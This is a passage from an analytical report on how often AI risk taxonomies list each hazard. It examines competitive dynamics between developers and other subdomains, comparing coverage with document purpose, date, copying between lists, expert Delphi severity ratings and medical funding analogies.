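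A document's purpose makes even more difference to what it lists. Eleven documents mention evaluation, assessment or a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) in their titles. Ten of them list toxic content, nine list false or misleading information, and none lists competitive dynamics or governance failure. In the whole collection, 24 documents list at least one of those last two hazards. If those 24 were distributed at random, there would be about a 0.3% chance that none of them would be among the 11.

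Documents about governance show the opposite pattern. Five of the eight with "governance", "regulation" or a related word in the title list competitive dynamics, compared with eight of the other 55. If the 13 listings were distributed at random among the 63 documents, five or more would fall in the governance group less than 1% of the time. Sorting the documents by their stated aims could be more accurate than sorting them by title, but the difference between none of 11 and five of eight would probably remain.

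Because of their purpose, testing documents seem more likely to list hazards that can be found in a model's answers, and they omit others even when good measurements exist. A team can give a model a thousand prompts and count the toxic answers, but no set of prompts will show whether its developer shortened safety testing to beat a rival. Ease of measurement in general doesn't seem to explain the pattern. Engineers can measure electricity and water use, yet only two of the 11 testing documents list environmental harm, compared with 22 of the other 52 documents.

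Ease of measurement does not explain the overall ranking either. Conflicting goals are hard to test for, yet 48% of all documents list them. AI welfare fits the explanation better, since there is no agreed test for whether a system is sentient, but only two documents list it, and a count that low would fit almost any explanation. Roytburg and Miller describe a related complaint from engineers that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" lack the technical detail they need to change a model. That could lead authors to list the measurable parts of fairness, such as different error rates, and omit the rest. The grid cannot show whether this happens, because the measurable parts and the rest would both come under discrimination.

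Taxonomies may list a hazard because governments can easily regulate it, but this reason is also hard to separate from a taxonomy's purpose. Governance documents often cover competitive dynamics, which suggests that they include hazards that law or international agreements might address, though the laws themselves would be better evidence of that.

The documents' purpose is the best-supported explanation for the low coverage of the race between developers, but only a partial one. Without the 11 testing documents, coverage would be 25%, still well below the average for all subdomains. But if MIT's team had happened to find 20 documents about governance and eight about testing, the race would probably not look rare.

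### Publication date

A hazard that people notice late will remain rare in a pooled count for years. Suppose a collection has 60 documents from before anyone recognised the hazard, and half of all later documents list it. After ten new documents, five of 70 list it, or 7%. After 60 new documents, 30 of 120 list it, or 25%. Coverage would reach 35%, the average in the Repository, only after 140 new documents.

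Multi-agent risks show the effect. They became a subdomain only after Hammond and colleagues' report of February 2025. The three documents that list this subdomain are all from 2024 or 2025, so coverage is 5% overall but 13% among documents from those two years. Two of the five documents from 2025 list it. The MIT AI Risk Repository added nine documents in December 2025, and two of them also appear to list it, since coverage rose from three documents to five.

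Later publications also give more space to multi-agent risks. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) has a companion report on managing the risks of AI agents (systems that can carry out tasks on their own), which includes "Multi-Agent Stability" among its principles, alongside established ones such as human oversight. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on how language models collude in simulated markets, has a section on taxonomies of multi-agent risks that cites several besides Hammond and colleagues'. One of them, by Idowu and colleagues, classifies ways to prevent collusion. These publications show growing interest, but they are too few to show how much coverage will rise, and most specialised taxonomies would not qualify for the Repository anyway.

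Some people had thought of the hazard before 2024. Hammond and colleagues' report, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), cites a 2006 paper by Mogul on failures that emerge when several agents interact, although Mogul was not writing about advanced AI. Specialists knew about such failures long before general taxonomies began to list them. Coverage depends on when taxonomy writers learn of a hazard, which may be long after its discovery.

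A pooled count can hide other changes too. The share of documents that list toxic content rises from 13% in 2016–2022 to 48% in 2024–2025, while the share that list governance failure falls from 44% to 22%. The pooled figures, 33% and 30%, suggest that the two hazards are listed about equally often, which was true only in 2023.

Date explains much less about competitive dynamics. Coverage was 19% in documents up to 2022, 17% in those from 2023 and 26% in those from 2024–2025, and a change of three documents would remove the difference. Coverage rose sharply after version 1, when 36% of the added documents listed competitive dynamics, but a recent increase in concern does not seem to be the main reason. Six of the 15 added documents from 2024–2025 list competitive dynamics, while none of the eight documents from 2024 in the original set does. These two groups cover almost the same period,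 so the difference must come mainly from something other than date, or from chance, which would produce a split this uneven about 5% of the time.

Subject matter may explain part of the increase, because four of the original eight documents have language models, ChatGPT or generative AI in the title, compared with three of the added 15. Recommendations may also have contributed. Whenever the team added a document, it emailed the authors to ask for more, so a few recommenders interested in governance could have brought in a series of documents that list the race. The August 2024 and April 2025 figures differ partly because the team asked different people, so the increase is not good evidence of a trend in what authors believe.

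### Borrowing from earlier lists

Authors rarely build a taxonomy from scratch. Slattery and colleagues classify 20 of the 65 documents as narrative reviews or surveys of existing literature and seven as systematic reviews, so at least 27 partly collect earlier work. A hazard's presence in a review may show only that it was already in the literature.

If authors copy from one another, later taxonomies should often include the hazards in a well-known early list and rarely include those it omitted. The obvious candidate for such a list is the one by Weidinger and colleagues. Their 2021 preprint had 1,106 citations in March 2025, and the 2022 conference version had 668. Both list the same 13 subdomains, and their 2023 paper lists those and two more. None of the three includes competitive dynamics.

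The next table leaves out these three papers. It shows the other 60 documents' average coverage of the 13 subdomains in the 2021 list and of the 11 missing from it.

| Documents | Number | The 13 subdomains in the 2021 list | The other 11 subdomains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2021 | 5 | 22% | 35% |
| From 2021, title mentions language models, ChatGPT or generative AI | 15 | 51% | 18% |
| From 2021, other titles | 40 | 37% | 32% |

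The change after 2021 is in the direction that copying would produce. However, there are only five early documents, and most of the preference for Weidinger and colleagues' hazards is in documents that, like theirs, are about language models. In the 40 documents on other subjects, the preference is slight. Two authors who each think carefully about language models will list many of the same hazards without copying. The Repository's team also built its categories from the 2022 version, so these hazards already had categories that fit them.

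Citation is also poor evidence of copying. Hammond and colleagues discuss at least six other documents from the collection, including those by Weidinger and colleagues, but their taxonomy has none of those documents' main categories. Co-authorship is also poor evidence, because someone can copy a list without ever meeting its author. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that their network does not measure influence through reading.

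Borrowing has two effects on the figures. One is that the collection contains less independent evidence than its size suggests. Statisticians estimate how much less with a formula for the effective number of documents:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of documents and m is the number in each group of related documents, assuming that all groups are the same size. The correlation r measures how alike documents in the same group are in whether they list a hazard. It is 0 if they are no more alike than documents from different groups, and 1 if they always agree. If the 63 documents formed 21 groups of three with r = 0.5, the calculation would be:

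63 / (1 + 2 × 0.5) = 63 / 2 = 31.5

So the 63 documents would carry about as much information as 32 independent ones. The 95% interval for competitive dynamics would widen from 12–32%, which assumes 63 independent documents, to 10–38%. The values of m and r are only illustrative, and the true amount of borrowing could be smaller or larger.

The other effect is worse, because copying can change the percentage itself, and the formula does not correct for that. Suppose, for example, that 60 authors write taxonomies. Forty work independently, and hazards A and B each appear in 30% of their lists. The other 20 copy an earlier list that contains A but not B.

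- Hazard A: 12 independent authors + 20 copies = 32 of 60, or 53%
- Hazard B: 12 independent authors + 0 copies = 12 of 60, or 20%

The independent authors are equally concerned about both hazards, but A appears in 53% of the taxonomies and B in 20%. A reader who saw only those percentages might well conclude that B is neglected. If we count the copied list once, A appears in 13 of 41 (32%) and B in 12 of 41 (29%), which comes close to reflecting the independent authors' equal concern.

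### Copying or agreement

Someone who trusts the counts could reply that repetition often shows agreement. Scientists repeat one another's conclusions when they find them convincing, and an author who starts from an existing list can still delete whatever seems unimportant. If 20 people review a list and all keep hazard A, counting them as one person ignores the evidence that they agreed.

This is a good reason not to dismiss a high count, but borrowing weakens the evidence from a low count more. The 20 authors in the example at least saw hazard A and chose to keep it. They may never have considered B, so its absence from their lists is almost no evidence of how important it is.

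One way to tell copying from agreement is to count each author group once. In version 3, Weidinger is the lead author of three documents, and Wirtz, Hendrycks and Bengio are each the lead author of two. Two others describe successive versions of a safety benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium. I merged each of these five sets into one document, which lists a hazard if any document in the set does. That leaves 57 documents. The share listing competitive dynamics rises from 21% to 23%, the share listing toxic content falls from 33% to 32%, and the share listing unfair discrimination stays at 63%. No subdomain's share changes by more than about four percentage points.

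Repetition by the same authors therefore does not explain why the race is rarely listed. It also cannot reduce the effective number of documents to 32. Even if the documents in each group agreed perfectly, the version of the formula for groups of unequal size would give about 52. A much lower number would require a lot of borrowing between groups with no authors in common.

Splitting the documents by year and type gives an indirect test of whether a hazard's count reflects independent agreement. If a hazard is common in only one kind of document, the count may come from a few influential lists or a shared purpose, as seems to be the case for toxic content. Independent agreement is more likely for hazards that are common in every kind, such as unfair discrimination, which is listed in 63% of journal and conference papers, 59% of preprints and 73% of reports, and in at least 54% of documents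 from each period. This supports independent agreement but doesn't prove it, because a famous list can reach professors, companies and civil servants.

A more direct test would compare the text of the documents. Two independent authors may both list privacy, but they are unlikely to describe it in the same words, put it in the same place among the same ten categories, or leave out the same obvious hazard. A researcher could search the original wording in the Repository's database for close matches, trace each match to the earliest document, and count each group of copied entries once. If competitive dynamics stayed near 21% after that, borrowing would no longer be a serious explanation for its low coverage.

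## Choosing a measure of importance

Coverage tracks importance if taxonomies list important hazards more often than unimportant ones. Testing whether it does requires first choosing a measure of importance, and a hazard can rank near the top by one measure and near the bottom by another. In the strict sense, importance is expected harm, but people who call a hazard important often mean that it would be terrible if it happened, or that it already hurts many people.

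### Five measures

Two invented hazards, both considered over the next ten years, illustrate the choice. The first is frequent and mild. Each year, criminals use AI-generated voices to cheat 200,000 new victims out of €500 each. The second is rare and extreme. There is a 5% chance that an AI-assisted attack will black out a region of 2 million people, at a cost of €2 billion, and a 1% chance that it will black out a whole country of 40 million, at a cost of €40 billion. No such attack has happened yet.

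When a hazard has several possible outcomes, as the blackouts do, its expected harm is the sum over all of them:

- voice scams: 10 × 200,000 × €500 = €1 billion
- blackouts: (0.05 × €2 billion) + (0.01 × €40 billion) = €500 million

The table adds four other measures. It treats a single event that costs at least €10 billion as a catastrophe.

| Measure | Voice scams | Blackouts | Ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
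| Expected harm | €1 billion | €500 million | Scams |
| Probability of catastrophe | 0% | 1% | Blackouts |
| Severity if it occurs, per event | €500 | €8.3 billion on average | Blackouts |
| Harm already occurring, per year | €100 million | None | Scams |
| Expected number of people affected | 2 million | 500,000 | Scams |

Expected harm uses the most information, but it treats a steady loss and a small chance of ruin as equal if they have the same average. It can also depend heavily on the least certain number. If the chance of a national blackout were 3% instead of 1%, the expected harm from blackouts would be €1.3 billion and the ranking would reverse. It would be very hard to show which probability is right.

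The probability of catastrophe suits a government planning emergency reserves. It leaves out all harm below the threshold, including all harm from the scams, and treats a disaster just above the threshold the same as one a thousand times worse. The threshold is also a choice, and at €1 billion the probability for blackouts would be 6%.

Severity leaves out probability, so a far-fetched hazard could rank first. It also needs a unit, since one scam costs €500 but ten years of scams cost €1 billion. *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) gives figures for 41 causes of death in the United States that show the same difficulty. Heart disease killed more people than any other single disease on the list, about 360,000 a year per 100 million residents. Floods killed about 100, but had the highest estimated number of deaths per fatal episode, at 5.6. Homicide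 had the highest rating for the chance that a person who experiences the event will die. "Most severe" could therefore mean floods or homicide, though both killed far fewer people than heart disease.

Harm already occurring is the least speculative measure, because people can observe it. It leaves out hazards that have not yet caused harm, and it makes a hazard look minor if people are preventing it successfully. The number of people affected is fairly easy to understand, but a person who loses €500 counts as much as a person who dies.

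Every measure also requires a time period. Extending the example to thirty years would triple the expected harm from both hazards if nothing else changed, so their order would stay the same. If banks learned to stop the scams after ten years while the risk of blackouts continued, the scams would still cost €1 billion in total, but the expected harm from blackouts would be about €1.5 billion. A longer period gives more weight to hazards that will persist or grow.

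Finally, choosing a measure requires deciding whose harm counts. A national regulator might leave out victims abroad, and few measures include people not yet born. The Delphi study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked experts to rate severity on a five-level scale, and its results probably undercount harm to animals, according to its limitations section.

The choice of measure affects the ranking of the race between AI developers more than that of most hazards. The race does little direct harm, so it would rank low by the number of people affected or the harm already occurring. It could rank much higher by the probability of catastrophe, if it leads companies to release dangerous systems. Unfair discrimination would probably rank high by the first two measures and lower by the third. Whether the race is as important as discrimination may therefore depend on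 the measure used.

### Research funding and the burden of disease

Medical researchers have faced the same choice for decades, with better data. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) publishes its spending on each disease, so researchers can compare that spending with the disease's burden, meaning the harm it does to the population.

Gross, Anderson and Powe (1999) compared NIH spending on 29 conditions in 1996 with six measures of disease burden: incidence (new cases in a year), prevalence (the number of people who have the disease at a given time), days in hospital, deaths, years of life lost (which gives more weight to deaths at a young age), and disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). One DALY is one lost year of healthy life, so a death 20 years early counts as 20 DALYs, and 20 years with an illness that removes 30% of a person's health counts as 6.

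Gillum, Gouveia and colleagues repeated the comparison in *NIH Disease Funding Levels and Burden of Disease* (2011), using spending from 2006 and disease burden from 2004. The table shows both sets of results. A correlation ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship. P is the probability of finding a correlation at least as strong as the one observed if there were no real relationship.

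| Measure of burden | Correlation with funding, 1996 | Variation in funding explained, 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Incidence | No relationship (P = 0.82) | None (P = 0.51) |
| Prevalence | No relationship (P = 0.23) | 6% (P = 0.10) |
| Days in hospital | No relationship (P = 0.21) | 15% (P = 0.02) |
| Deaths | 0.40 (P = 0.03) | 8% (P = 0.08) |
| Years of life lost | 0.42 (P = 0.02) | 12% (P = 0.03) |
| DALYs | 0.62 (P < 0.001) | 33% (P = 0.001) |

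Whether the NIH seems to spend more on diseases that do more harm depends on how harm is measured. A researcher who looked only at incidence would conclude that it doesn't, and one who looked only at DALYs would conclude that it does, even if both used the same budget and calculated correctly.

DALYs came first in both studies, so their lead is less likely to be due to chance. The 1996 study alone would be weaker evidence, because it covered only 29 conditions and the 95% intervals around its correlations overlap, running from 0.33 to 0.80 for DALYs and from 0.04 to 0.67 for deaths. Gillum and colleagues calculate that DALYs explained 39% of the variation in 1996 and 33% in 2006, but a six-point difference among so few conditions is weak evidence of a decline.

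The measures rank the diseases very differently, as these five conditions from Gillum and colleagues' data show. Each number is a rank among the 29 conditions.

| Condition | Funding | Incidence | Deaths | DALYs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS | 1 | 19 | 16 | 14 |
| Dental and oral disorders | 7 | 1 | Joint last | 18 |
| Depression | 15 | 3 | 24 | 1 |
| Lung cancer | 18 | 15 | 3 | 7 |
| Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | 26 | 11 | 5 | 5 |

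Depression received $335 million in 2006, which looks high for its rank by deaths (24th) but very low for its rank by DALYs (first).

The scale used to compare the figures can matter as much as the measure. Gillum and colleagues used logarithms, so a doubling from $20 million to $40 million counts the same as one from $1 billion to $2 billion. On that scale, the correlation between funding and DALYs is about 0.6. Recalculating it from their table in plain dollars gives 0.07, mainly because the NIH spent $2.9 billion on AIDS, nearly three times as much as on any other condition. Excluding AIDS raises the plain-dollar correlation to 0.28.

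This helps explain why later studies seem to contradict each other. *The persistence of very low correlations between NIH research funding and disease burdens* (Carter and Gevorkian, 2024) compared each disease's share of funding with its share of burden, without taking logarithms. None of its five measures explained more than about 5% of the variation in 2019 funding across 26 conditions, even without AIDS. *Allocation of National Institutes of Health Funding by Disease Category* (Ballreich, Gross and colleagues, 2021) used logarithms and a wider set of 46 diseases, and found that DALYs explained 29% of the variation in funding for the same year.

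Ranks are another way to limit the effect of extreme cases. In Gillum and colleagues' data, funding has a rank correlation of 0.59 with DALYs, 0.32 with deaths, and 0.26 with incidence. A coverage gap is a difference between ranks, so one extreme hazard cannot distort the gaps for all the others. But ranks hide the size of differences. Depression and injuries are one rank apart by DALYs and differ by less than 2%, while AIDS and diabetes are one rank apart by funding and differ by $1.9 billion.

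### Cases far from the trend

Gillum and colleagues identified which diseases received unusually high or low funding, which an overall correlation does not show. They fitted a line through the 29 conditions, used it to predict each condition's funding from its DALYs, and subtracted the prediction from the actual amount. AIDS received $2,474 million more than predicted. Depression received $719 million less, injuries $691 million less and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease $613 million less.

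Gillum and colleagues then tried two other models. One added the income of charities for each disease, and the other predicted no money for a disease with no burden. Funding for AIDS was at least $1.8 billion above the prediction in all three models, and funding for depression was at least $689 million below it. But funding for perinatal conditions, which affect babies around the time of birth, was $297 million above the prediction in the first model, $114 million above it in the second and $194 million below it in the third. The results for AIDS and depression are therefore much better supported than the result for perinatal conditions. Gross and colleagues had found something similar in 1996. Whether some diseases seemed underfunded depended on the measure, but AIDS, breast cancer, diabetes and dementia received relatively generous funding by every measure they used.

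A condition's position relative to the trend line does not show whether it receives a fair share, because the line only describes how the NIH usually spends its money. In 2006, a condition with twice the DALYs of another typically received only about 37% more. Peptic ulcer looks underfunded because it received $105 million less than the line predicted, but it received about $425 per DALY, close to the average for all 29 conditions and nearly six times as much as depression. If every funder gives too little to the largest problems, the trend will include that mistake, and a large problem that receives too little will look normal.

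The diseases far from the trend also need individual explanations. Carter and Gevorkian note that research on HIV contributed to treatments for hepatitis C, so some of the money the NIH counts under AIDS has helped other patients. A disease may also receive little because scientists have few promising ideas about it. Ballreich and colleagues doubt that this explains the general pattern, because the same diseases would have to remain the most promising for many years. They found that funding in 2008 explained 88% of the variation in funding across diseases in 2019. After they accounted for earlier funding, burden no longer had a statistically significant effect, and changes in burden barely correlated with changes in funding (0.08). Budgets are largely carried over from earlier years, and some taxonomies similarly reuse earlier lists.

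### Causes of death in the news

Listing a hazard in a taxonomy takes few resources, so in that respect it resembles a newspaper mention more than a research grant. Studies have found a weaker connection between news coverage and harm than the better results show for NIH funding.

Lichtenstein and colleagues read a local newspaper in Eugene, Oregon, on 184 days in 1975 and counted the deaths it reported from each of their 41 causes. On a logarithmic scale, the correlation between these counts and actual death rates was only 0.33. The newspaper reported 278 homicides and 29 suicides, although suicide was the more common cause of death. Nineteen causes did not appear at all, including poisoning by vitamins, which killed about one American a year, and diabetes, which killed about 39,000. Readers could not tell from their absence which of the two killed more people.

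The measure of attention mattered too. The newspaper reported 2.5 times as many deaths from homicide as from all diseases combined, but gave homicide almost seven times as much space. In AI risk taxonomies, a hazard's coverage and its entry share can differ in the same way.

Combs and Slovic published a fuller analysis in 1979. In a passage quoted on the website *Charting Death*, they report that there were about three times as many articles about homicides as about all diseases, and that the homicide articles were more than twice as long as those about deaths from diseases and accidents. According to the quotation, diseases killed almost 1,000 times as many people as homicides, but the rates in the 1978 paper give a ratio of about 92, so "1,000" is probably a copying error for "100".

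The pattern persists in Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025), which compares US deaths from 15 causes in 2023 with coverage of those causes in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and Fox News. Heart disease and cancer caused 56% of the deaths and received 7% of the coverage, while homicide and terrorism received more than half of the coverage. In a methodology note with the same title, Acisu (2025) reports similar results for more than 200 US news sources. The three outlets differ politically, but their coverage is much more similar to one another's than to the actual shares of deaths. Agreement between sources, whether news outlets or taxonomies, can therefore come from shared habits of selection.

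Our World in Data also calculates that terrorism's share of *New York Times* coverage was over 18,000 times its share of deaths. That figure depends heavily on the period, because terrorism killed only 16 people in the United States that year. With 1,600 deaths and the same coverage, the ratio would be about 180. Harm in a single year is a poor measure for any hazard that causes few deaths in most years but very many in occasional years.

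A longer study by Calvin Isch, a doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania, avoids part of this problem. It compares monthly deaths from 14 risks between 1999 and 2020 with newspaper coverage, according to Media Bias Detector's *Death in the News*. The Daily Pennsylvanian (2025) reports that the study used more than 800,000 articles. Isch found that newspapers covered sensational risks far more than chronic illness. Changes in death rates explained only a tiny fraction of the changes in coverage, according to Our World in Data's summary of his results.

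Attention to a single hazard can still follow the harm it does. *Death and the Media* (2024) compares weekly newspaper articles about typhoid with weekly deaths and cases in six US cities between 1890 and 1938. Newspapers published more about typhoid when more people caught it or died of it, although other factors also affected the coverage. So even if taxonomies do not list hazards in order of importance, they could list one hazard more often over time because it is doing more harm.

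### Using the method for AI

The health studies offer a practical method for comparing coverage with importance. A researcher should choose several measures before seeing the results, because reporting only the strongest of six correlations will exaggerate the connection. The researcher should then report the correlation for every measure, including those close to zero, and repeat the calculation on another scale and without the most extreme case. After that, the researcher can examine the hazards that lie far from the trend on every measure. With only 24 subdomains, a correlation weaker than about 0.40 would be hard to distinguish from chance.

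But the comparison with medicine has limits. Disease burden measures illness and death that have already happened, based largely on death certificates, hospital records and surveys. Researchers also use judgement to fill gaps in the data and decide how much health each disability removes. Most of the harm in debates about AI has not happened, so its size has to be predicted. AI risk also has no accepted unit, comparable to the DALY, for measuring a biased hiring decision, a stolen identity and a loss of control over an AI system on one scale.

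Medicine also has rules for avoiding double counting. As Acisu notes, the US death statistics assign one main cause to every death. No similar rule exists for AI hazards, which often cause one another. Suppose a faulty AI system would do €10 billion of damage, and a race between developers raises the chance of this from 1% to 2%. One analyst might count the whole €200 million of expected harm under faulty systems. Another might count €100 million of it under the race, because the race doubled the expected harm. The first analyst would then give the race no importance, and the second would rank it equal to faulty systems, although they agree on every probability and cost.

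Estimates of importance may also depend on the attention a hazard receives. In Lichtenstein and colleagues' study, participants tended to overestimate the causes of death that a newspaper reported often. The correlation between their errors and the newspaper's coverage was 0.59 in one group and 0.56 in another. Later evidence is less clear. Becker (2024) describes a re-evaluation by Pachur, who found in two more recent studies that people were no more likely to overestimate dramatic causes of death than undramatic ones. Experts on AI may resist such influence better than the public, but many of them have read the taxonomies, and some have written them. If their ratings agree with how often taxonomies list each hazard, part of the agreement could come from the lists themselves. For hazards that have not yet done any harm, there are no death statistics to check the ratings against.

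## Comparing coverage with expert ratings

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* is the obvious source of ratings to compare with coverage, because it uses the Repository's 24 subdomains. Its 272 experts finished their ratings in November 2025. All the coverage figures in this section come from version 4 of the Repository, which came out a month later.

### How the experts rated the hazards

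To join the panel, people needed at least two years' relevant work experience or at least three substantive contributions to research on AI risk and governance. Members came from 37 countries, although 79% were in Europe or North America. About 45% worked at universities, and only nine worked at companies that develop the most advanced AI.

The survey had three rounds, in September, October and November 2025. In the later rounds, experts saw charts of the panel's answers and the reasons behind them. Each expert's earlier answers were already filled in on the form, so a rating stayed the same unless the expert changed it. 214 people (79%) completed all three rounds.

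Experts rated severity only for hazards they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranges from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. Competitive dynamics had 68 raters.

For each hazard, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. The scale covers ten kinds of harm. MIT FutureTech publishes it in full, and these are three of the ten:

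| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Harm to democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most minor violations |
| 2 Minor | Severe injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3 Substantial | 1–99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4 Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
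| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

If a hazard could do several kinds of harm, experts were to use the highest level that any of them reached.

The experts answered for two scenarios. "Business as usual" assumes that organisations and governments continue what they already do but add no new measures against AI risks. "Pragmatic mitigations" assumes that they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. The team deliberately kept the second description short, so experts may have imagined quite different policies.

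The answers produce two measures. One is the probability of catastrophe, which is simply the points given to level 5. The other is mean severity, which multiplies each level by its probability. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* gives the example of a hazard with a 20% chance of negligible harm, 30% minor, 30% substantial, 15% severe and 5% catastrophic:

(0.20 × 1) + (0.30 × 2) + (0.30 × 3) + (0.15 × 4) + (0.05 × 5) = 2.55

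Mean severity sounds like expected harm, but it is something else. Each step up the scale counts as one point, although the financial losses grow about a hundredfold or more. Suppose that a typical minor loss is $100,000, a substantial one $10 million, a severe one $1 billion and a catastrophic one $1 trillion. Two invented hazards then compare as follows:

- Hazard A has a 50% chance of substantial harm and a 50% chance of severe harm. Its mean severity is 3.5, and its expected loss is about $505 million.
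- Hazard B has an 80% chance of minor harm and a 20% chance of catastrophe. Its mean severity is 2.6, and its expected loss is about $200 billion.

Hazard B ranks lower, although its expected loss is nearly 400 times larger. Because a catastrophe causes far larger losses than any less severe outcome, the probability of catastrophe is likely the better guide to importance in the strict sense. But that probability depends on the threshold for a catastrophe. The team first set the threshold for financial losses at $10 billion, then raised it to $100 billion when a pilot test with six experts suggested that $10 billion was too low. A loss of $50 billion now falls between levels 4 and 5.

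### The ratings beside the coverage table

The paper gives numbers for the mean severity of the top five hazards and for the probability of catastrophe from several more. The figures for environmental harm under business as usual and for false information under pragmatic mitigations come from a trade press article, PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*. A dash marks a value that appears only in the study's charts and open data. Tied hazards each receive the average of their ranks.

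| Subdomain | Coverage | Rank by coverage | Mean severity | Catastrophe, business as usual | Catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI possessing dangerous capabilities | 26% | 19 | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 21% | 20 | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 60% | 2 | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 41% | 8 | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
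| False or misleading information | 37% | 10.5 | 3.44 | 12.8% | 7% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 49% | 6 | – | about 17% | 9% |
| Environmental harm | 38% | 9 | – | 17% | 12% |
| Governance failure | 27% | 18 | – | 14% | – |
| Increased inequality | 44% | 7 | – | – | 11% |

Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 hazards at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030. Under pragmatic mitigations, only five stayed above 10%, but all 24 stayed above 5%. Mean severity fell for every hazard, by 0.36 to 0.53 points.

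If taxonomies tended to list the most severe hazards, the top five should have high coverage. Their coverage averages 37%, close to the 35% average for all 24 hazards. This is a weak test because five hazards drawn at random would typically average within about 6 points of 35%, so only a strong tendency would have been detectable. Coverage also varies widely within the top five. Weapons and cyberattacks is among the most listed hazards in the table, while competitive dynamics and dangerous capabilities are near the bottom.

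### Rank correlation

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For each hazard, one takes the difference d between its two ranks and squares it. With n hazards, the correlation is:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

Eight hazards have a published probability of catastrophe under business as usual, which makes them a convenient example. Each is ranked from 1 to 8 within this group. Three have probabilities that round to 17%, so they share fifth place.

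| Subdomain | Rank by probability | Rank by coverage | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 1 | 7 | 36 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Power centralization | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 5 | 2 | 9 |
| Environmental harm | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Competitive dynamics | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| Governance failure | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| False information | 8 | 5 | 9 |

The squared rank differences add up to 66, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 66) ÷ (8 × 63) = 0.21. This is a weak positive correlation, but eight hazards are far too few to rely on. Leaving out dangerous capabilities raises ρ to 0.68. The eight are also not typical, since the paper mostly gives figures for the highest-rated hazards.

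The only ranks available for mean severity are the top five and overreliance's 20th place. These six ranks limit the possible values of the correlation but do not determine it. It makes sense to leave out AI welfare at first, because the severity scale does not cover harm to AI systems. When the other 23 hazards are ranked, the squared differences between coverage rank and severity rank for these six add up to 725.5, of which dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics account for 648.

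The remaining 17 hazards could be in any order. The correlation for all 23 would be 0.57 if their order matched coverage as closely as possible and −0.59 if it were the exact reverse. The average over all possible orders is −0.01. So the published ranks rule out a close match between severity and coverage, but the correlation could still be moderately positive or negative. The full ratings, which the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Delphi findings* displays in interactive charts, would give the exact correlation.

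AI welfare has the lowest coverage and also received low ratings. If it ranked last by severity, including it would raise the correlation's range to between −0.40 and 0.63, and the average from −0.01 to 0.11. Most of any apparent agreement would then come from a hazard that the scale could not measure. Anyone who reports the full correlation should therefore give it both with and without AI welfare.

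The study's supplement does give complete figures for the number of panel members who claimed expertise in each hazard. The rank correlation between this number and coverage is 0.00, or −0.12 if AI welfare is excluded. For example, 109 experts claimed expertise in multi-agent risks, which 7% of taxonomies list, and 100 claimed it in unfair discrimination, which 63% list. The panel isn't a random sample of the field, and it's easy to claim expertise, but the figures don't support the idea that few people know about the rarely listed hazards.

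### The largest gaps

A positive coverage gap here means that a hazard ranks higher with the experts than it does by coverage. By mean severity, the two largest gaps among the published ratings are equal:

- dangerous capabilities: 19 − 1 = 18
- competitive dynamics: 20 − 2 = 18

The negative gaps are smaller. Overreliance on AI ranks 14.5 by coverage and 20 by severity, a gap of −5.5. Unfair discrimination ranks first by coverage but is not among the five most severe hazards, so its gap is −5 or lower.

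The gap for dangerous capabilities is less impressive than it looks, because the two rankings treat overlapping hazards differently. Each entry counts towards only one subdomain, so an entry about AI that helps someone make a biological weapon would probably count towards weapons and cyberattacks and not dangerous capabilities. The Delphi team notes that this example plausibly belongs in both, so the same disaster can raise experts' severity ratings for both. Coverage of dangerous capabilities in version 3 would also have doubled if that subdomain had been merged with AI that pursues its own goals.

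Double counting could also have raised the experts' rating of competitive dynamics, because the definition they read mentions "unsafe and error-prone systems" as a result of the race. If they included the harm from those systems in their rating, a taxonomy that lists faulty systems covers part of what worried them.

The race's position also depends on which question the experts were answering:

| Measure | Rank of competitive dynamics | Coverage gap |
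|---|---|---|
| Mean severity, business as usual | 2 | 18 |
| Probability of catastrophe, business as usual | 4 at best | 16 at most |
| Top-three concern | 6 at best | 14 at most |
| Probability of catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations | 7 at best | 13 at most |

The third row comes from a separate question, which asked all 272 experts to choose up to three hazards that worried them most. The experts most often chose weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), power centralization (23.5%), large-scale disinformation (22.1%), dangerous capabilities (21.6%), and pollution of the information ecosystem (21.6%). Coverage of these five hazards averages 39%, which is also close to the overall average.

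Pollution of the information ecosystem ranks 21.5 by coverage and 4.5 by concern. This gap of 17 is almost as large as the race's gap between coverage and severity, yet information pollution isn't among the five hazards rated most severe. A reader looking for an overlooked hazard would therefore choose the race based on severity but information pollution based on concern, even though the same panel rated both. Dangerous capabilities has a large gap on both measures.

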